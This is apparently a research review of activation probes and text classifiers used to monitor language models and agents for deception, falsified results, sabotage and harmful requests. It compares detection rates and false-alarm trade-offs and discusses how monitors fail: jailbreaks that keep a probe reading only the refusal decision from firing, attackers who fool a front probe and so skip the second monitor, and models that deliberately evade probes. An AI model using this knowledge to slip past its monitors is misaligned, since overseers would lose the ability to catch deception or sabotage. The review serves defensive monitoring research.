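Like Gao's monitor, the deception probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) ranked cases very well but missed many deceptive ones when false alarms had to be rare. The study replayed AI agents' records through GLM-4.7-Flash and read its activations at layer 27. On records from Gemini agents, the probe for falsified results ranked a deceptive case above an honest one 97.9% of the time. It detected 56.8% of the deceptive records when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

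Reflection AI's probe has about 350,000 weights and carries a running memory from token to token. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless conversations, it detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a much larger language model that read the text. With a 1% threshold, the figures were 65.0% and 27.7%. The comparison favours the probe in two ways. The probe had trained on about a million chunks labelled by the same procedure as the test data, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks at the 5% threshold, 10.8% compared with 7.2%. The probe still did better when Alfano and colleagues compared the two across a range of false-alarm rates.

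The probe's advantage was much smaller for whole conversations, where it detected 94.1% and Kimi K3 detected 92.6%. The probe raised an alert in 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions and Kimi K3 in 0.03%, although Kimi K3 judged whole sessions here instead of checking every token. The text monitors were also better on isolated requests when the operator could tolerate only a few false alarms. The probe is therefore most useful for locating harm during a long task.

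The probe also adds more overhead than you would expect from its size. When it ran on the same processors as the language model, it reduced output by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but required a fifth processor on top of the model's four.

### Comparing probes with gradients

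*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes the most direct comparison, using a model's judgements of statements as true or false. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It ranks the features by how strongly a probe relies on them, and again by the gradient of the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False".

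Removing the features near the top of both rankings changed the model's answers much more often than removing the same number of random features or features that only the probe used. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. This supports the expectation that a probe can read a feature well even when the model's output isn't sensitive to it. It doesn't show that a monitor built on the features with the largest gradients would do worse, because the experiment measured how removing features affected answers, not how well those features detect anything. The experiment also compared features within only one site, so it can't be used to rank layers.

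*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) trained a network on sequences from a simple random process, for which the correct probabilities at each step could be calculated exactly. An ordinary regression probe recovered these probabilities almost perfectly from the activations, but changing the activations along its direction had almost no effect. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gave probes with more than ten times the error, but with a suitable penalty, changing the activations along their directions mostly had the expected effect.

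Suppose a network uses one activation that equals a property z plus some noise, and ignores another that equals exactly 0.01z. Ordinary regression will put its weight on the second, because multiplying it by 100 gives z without error. A moderate penalty on large weights shifts the probe toward the first, despite its noise. The unpenalized probe is better for reading z on data like the training data, but the penalized probe is better for changing the output because it relies on the activation the network uses.

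*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* found that probe and intervention results agreed in one model but not in another. In Chameleon-7B, a probe could read information from a single direction at the chosen layer, and intervening along that direction produced a selective effect of 33 percentage points. In BAGEL, the corresponding direction was also informative, with a probe accuracy of 73%, but intervening along it had no significant selective effect. The paper recommends using a probe sweep to narrow the range of layers, then running interventions within that range. This takes less computation but can miss sites where probes perform poorly.

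*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) has the same limitation, since it tests interventions only at the five layers where each truth probe scores best. Searching only where probes score best would have missed the five attention heads that Wang and Veitch found.

There is good evidence that networks use some of the information probes can read. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks trained on the moves of the board game Othello and its variants. Probes can read the board state from the activations, and adding a probe's weights to the activations changed the network's play as though the board had changed. However, the intervention changed every layer at once, so the result doesn't identify which layer mattered.

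### Why a model may not use readable information

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives three reasons why an accurate probe need not show what a model uses. The probe may have learned something correlated with the property, such as word frequency. Later layers may never use the information. A very flexible probe may fit noise.

When two activations carry the same information, a probe can read it from one that has no effect on the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives an example in which two activations both equal X and the output equals the second. A probe on the first predicts both X and the output perfectly, but the output's gradient with respect to that activation is zero, and changing it does not affect the output.

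The paper proves an exact formula for the gap between the output change a probe implies and the one an intervention produces. One term is the average gradient multiplied by the difference between how activations naturally vary with the probe's score and how the intervention changes them. In the example, X naturally moves the two activations by (1, 1), while the intervention moves them by (1, 0). The difference and the gradient are both (0, 1), so their product is 1, which accounts for the whole gap. Estimating the terms takes one backward pass per prompt. The gradient can therefore show whether an existing probe also marks a good place to intervene, even if it didn't help choose the probe.

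Removing a probe's direction from the activations is a less reliable test. The removal replaces each activation h with h − (h·w)w, where w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. If the model still works, the information may be unnecessary, or the model may contain another copy of it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction cannot settle which is true. Training a new probe after the removal would show whether the property was still readable. The paper also found that the probe and the intervention were at different sites in the final layer of a Pythia model, because standard software returned the activations after normalisation while the intervention changed them before it.

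### When a monitor should read what the model uses

For inputs like the training data, a monitor's operator only needs the probe to detect the right cases. Whether the model uses the signal matters for new kinds of input, because an incidental association between the signal and those cases may disappear.

Suppose the model uses signal A, which has a separation of 2 between good and bad cases, but doesn't use signal B, which has a separation of 3. With midpoint thresholds, a probe makes errors in 16% of cases using A and 7% using B. On new inputs, A stays the same but B's separation falls to 0.5, which raises its error rate to 40%. B still makes fewer errors overall until the new inputs reach about 27% of traffic. An operator who expects attackers to look for unusual inputs might choose A anyway.

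This argument is stronger for a monitor of the model's own behaviour, such as sabotage. If an internal signal causes the sabotage, it should still be present when the same mechanism produces sabotage in a new setting. For harmful requests, the argument can fail because a successful jailbreak may prevent the model's internal representation of harm from leading to a refusal. A probe that reads this representation upstream of the decision to refuse could still raise an alert, but one that reads the decision itself would miss the attack. A model can also rely on an incidental association, so a large gradient does not guarantee that the signal is dependable.

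Probe accuracy can vary widely across new inputs. The Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6% of short attacks and 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. It missed 2.4% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, compared with 70.5% for the simple average. Reflection AI's probe detected 97.8% of harmful conversations and flagged 2.5% of harmless ones in its synthetic campaign. In deployment, it detected 92.5% and flagged 6.9%. These studies do not separate sites the model uses from sites it doesn't use, so the case for preferring the former is still theoretical.

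Matching the probe to the threat may help more. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that choosing the best single deception probe improved the ranking score by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The choices for each type were made with hindsight, but tests on synthetic data suggested that an operator who knows the type in advance could get much of the gain.

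### Adding a second monitor

Operators usually pair a probe with a language model that reads the text, because the two may make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on their set of attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a small text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the text classifier also reduced successful attacks more than combining the two text classifiers did. They tuned the weights for combining the scores on the test data, which could exaggerate the benefit, but equal weights did almost as well.

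In the system built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a text classifier. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. In a December 2025 trial on real traffic, which only recorded what the system would have done, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the system would have refused 0.05%. The system needed 3.5% as much computing as Anthropic's earlier safeguards. About 198,000 attempts to break it revealed one serious vulnerability, compared with five in 569,000 for a version without probes. The vulnerability counts are too small to show that the probe made the system harder to break.

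Two monitors run in sequence can do better than the stronger one alone, even without combining their scores. Suppose a text classifier detects 90% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of harmless ones, and a probe in front of it passes on 99% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the pair detects 89.1% of harmful prompts and flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. If the same harmless prompts mislead both, the false alarm rate stays close to 1%. Cunningham and colleagues saw a slight improvement of this kind in the biological-weapons experiments and attributed it to uncorrelated errors. They also warned that an attacker who can fool the probe bypasses the second monitor.

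Other designs use the second monitor only for doubtful cases. The Gemini researchers rely on the probe when its score is very low or very high, and on a language model otherwise. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes sending the cases with scores closest to the median to a second monitor and averaging the two scores, which worked more consistently than the other rules tested. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system with activation probes in the first layer, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response.

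Gao measures what a probe adds by comparing a text monitor alone with the same monitor plus the probe. The text monitor receives several predictions from a 14-billion-parameter model, so that the probe does not look useful only because the text monitor is weak.

There is less evidence about adding a second probe. The gain from reading all of Claude Sonnet 4's layers suggests the layers are not completely redundant. But each extra layer also gives the probe more weights to fit, and the layer may help by cancelling noise instead of carrying a separate signal. A fair test would add one layer at a time to an existing probe and report the change in detection at a fixed false alarm rate.

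### The missing comparison of sites

No published experiment compares monitors placed by gradient, at random and by a sweep with the same budget. The sweep will be hard to beat because it doesn't need a backward pass. Calculating a gradient also requires choosing an output score J, and it isn't obvious which output to score for a harmful request.

A gradient might still save work when there are too many activations to store. At two bytes per number, one layer of Qwen2.5-7B produces about 7 gigabytes of activations for a million-token prompt, and all 28 layers produce about 200 gigabytes. A researcher could calculate gradients on shorter prompts to narrow the choice of layers before collecting activations from long ones, though the best layer might be different for long prompts.

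A useful test would train the same kind of probe at each set of sites and at a fixed middle layer. It also needs several random sites, because probes work well at many layers, so a good result at a gradient-chosen site may not be due to the gradient. The test should rank the gradient method's sites both by the gradient alone and by the gradient multiplied by the difference between harmful and harmless activations. It should then measure detection at a 1% false-alarm rate on familiar and new inputs, with each probe on its own and alongside a text monitor. Alfano and colleagues also leave open how probes would perform against a model that deliberately evades them.
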